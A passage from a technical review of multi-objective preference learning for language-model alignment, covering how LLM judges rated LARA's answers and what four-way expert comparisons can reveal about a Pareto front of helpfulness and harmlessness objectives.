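Results can also depend on the kind of judge. When Chittepu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate LARA's answers from 1 to 10, its ratings for best-of-N hardly changed whether the multiplier was 0, 0.6 or 2. They attribute this to the judge, which seemed to merge helpfulness and harmlessness into general quality. Its ratings for the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models they used for evaluation, so they recommend the learned models. They may be right, but those models come from the same group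 as LARA's training data and may share its blind spots. Human ratings of the same answers could show which judge is more accurate.

### What comparisons can reveal about the front

Even perfectly consistent people may not reveal enough to reconstruct their objectives. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, where an expert compares two complete runs and gives one of four replies: the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable because each is better in some way. Drago and colleagues treat indecision as information about where the objectives conflict, whereas researchers usually discard pairs that people can't decide between.

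Let $\boldsymbol\delta$ be the list of differences in utility between the two runs, one for each objective. In their model, the chance of a clear preference grows with the sum of these differences, and the chance of an "incomparable" reply grows with their spread multiplied by the expert's sensitivity to conflict. The replies depend only on these two quantities, so they cannot distinguish between two sets of objectives that always give the same sums and scaled spreads.

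One consequence is that the learner can't distinguish a strong conflict from a sensitive expert using the replies. It has to assume a value for the expert's sensitivity, and if that value is too high, the learned conflict is too small. Suppose that C gives (7, 7) in the small example, so that A, B and C are all on the front, and that the learned differences between objectives are 30% of their true size. The learned scores are then (6.5, 3.5) for A, (3.5, 6.5) for B and (7, 7) for C. C now appears to dominate A and B, so a search of the learned front would never offer either of them to the user.

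Drago and colleagues prove what the learner can still recover, assuming that it matches the expert's replies exactly, doesn't underestimate the sensitivity, and uses weighted sums to search for policies. The policies that are best for equal weights are always the right ones. For other weights, the guarantee depends on the number of objectives:

| Objectives | What the replies determine | Policies found with the learned rewards |
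|---|---|---|
| 2 | the objectives, up to the size of the conflict and which is which | on the true front for positive weights, but possibly only part of it |
| 3 | infinitely many sets of objectives fit equally well | on the true front for weights near equal, and approximately Pareto-optimal for others |
| 4 or more | infinitely many sets fit equally well | no guarantee outside a small region around equal weights |

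The theorem also assumes that utility is a linear function of features the learner already knows. Safe RLHF asks people about helpfulness and harm separately, so the learner knows which objective each judgment concerns. This works only if people can judge each objective without being influenced by the other. Standard comparisons, which ask only which answer is better overall, provide even less information. They yield a single score that already includes the evaluators' trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.
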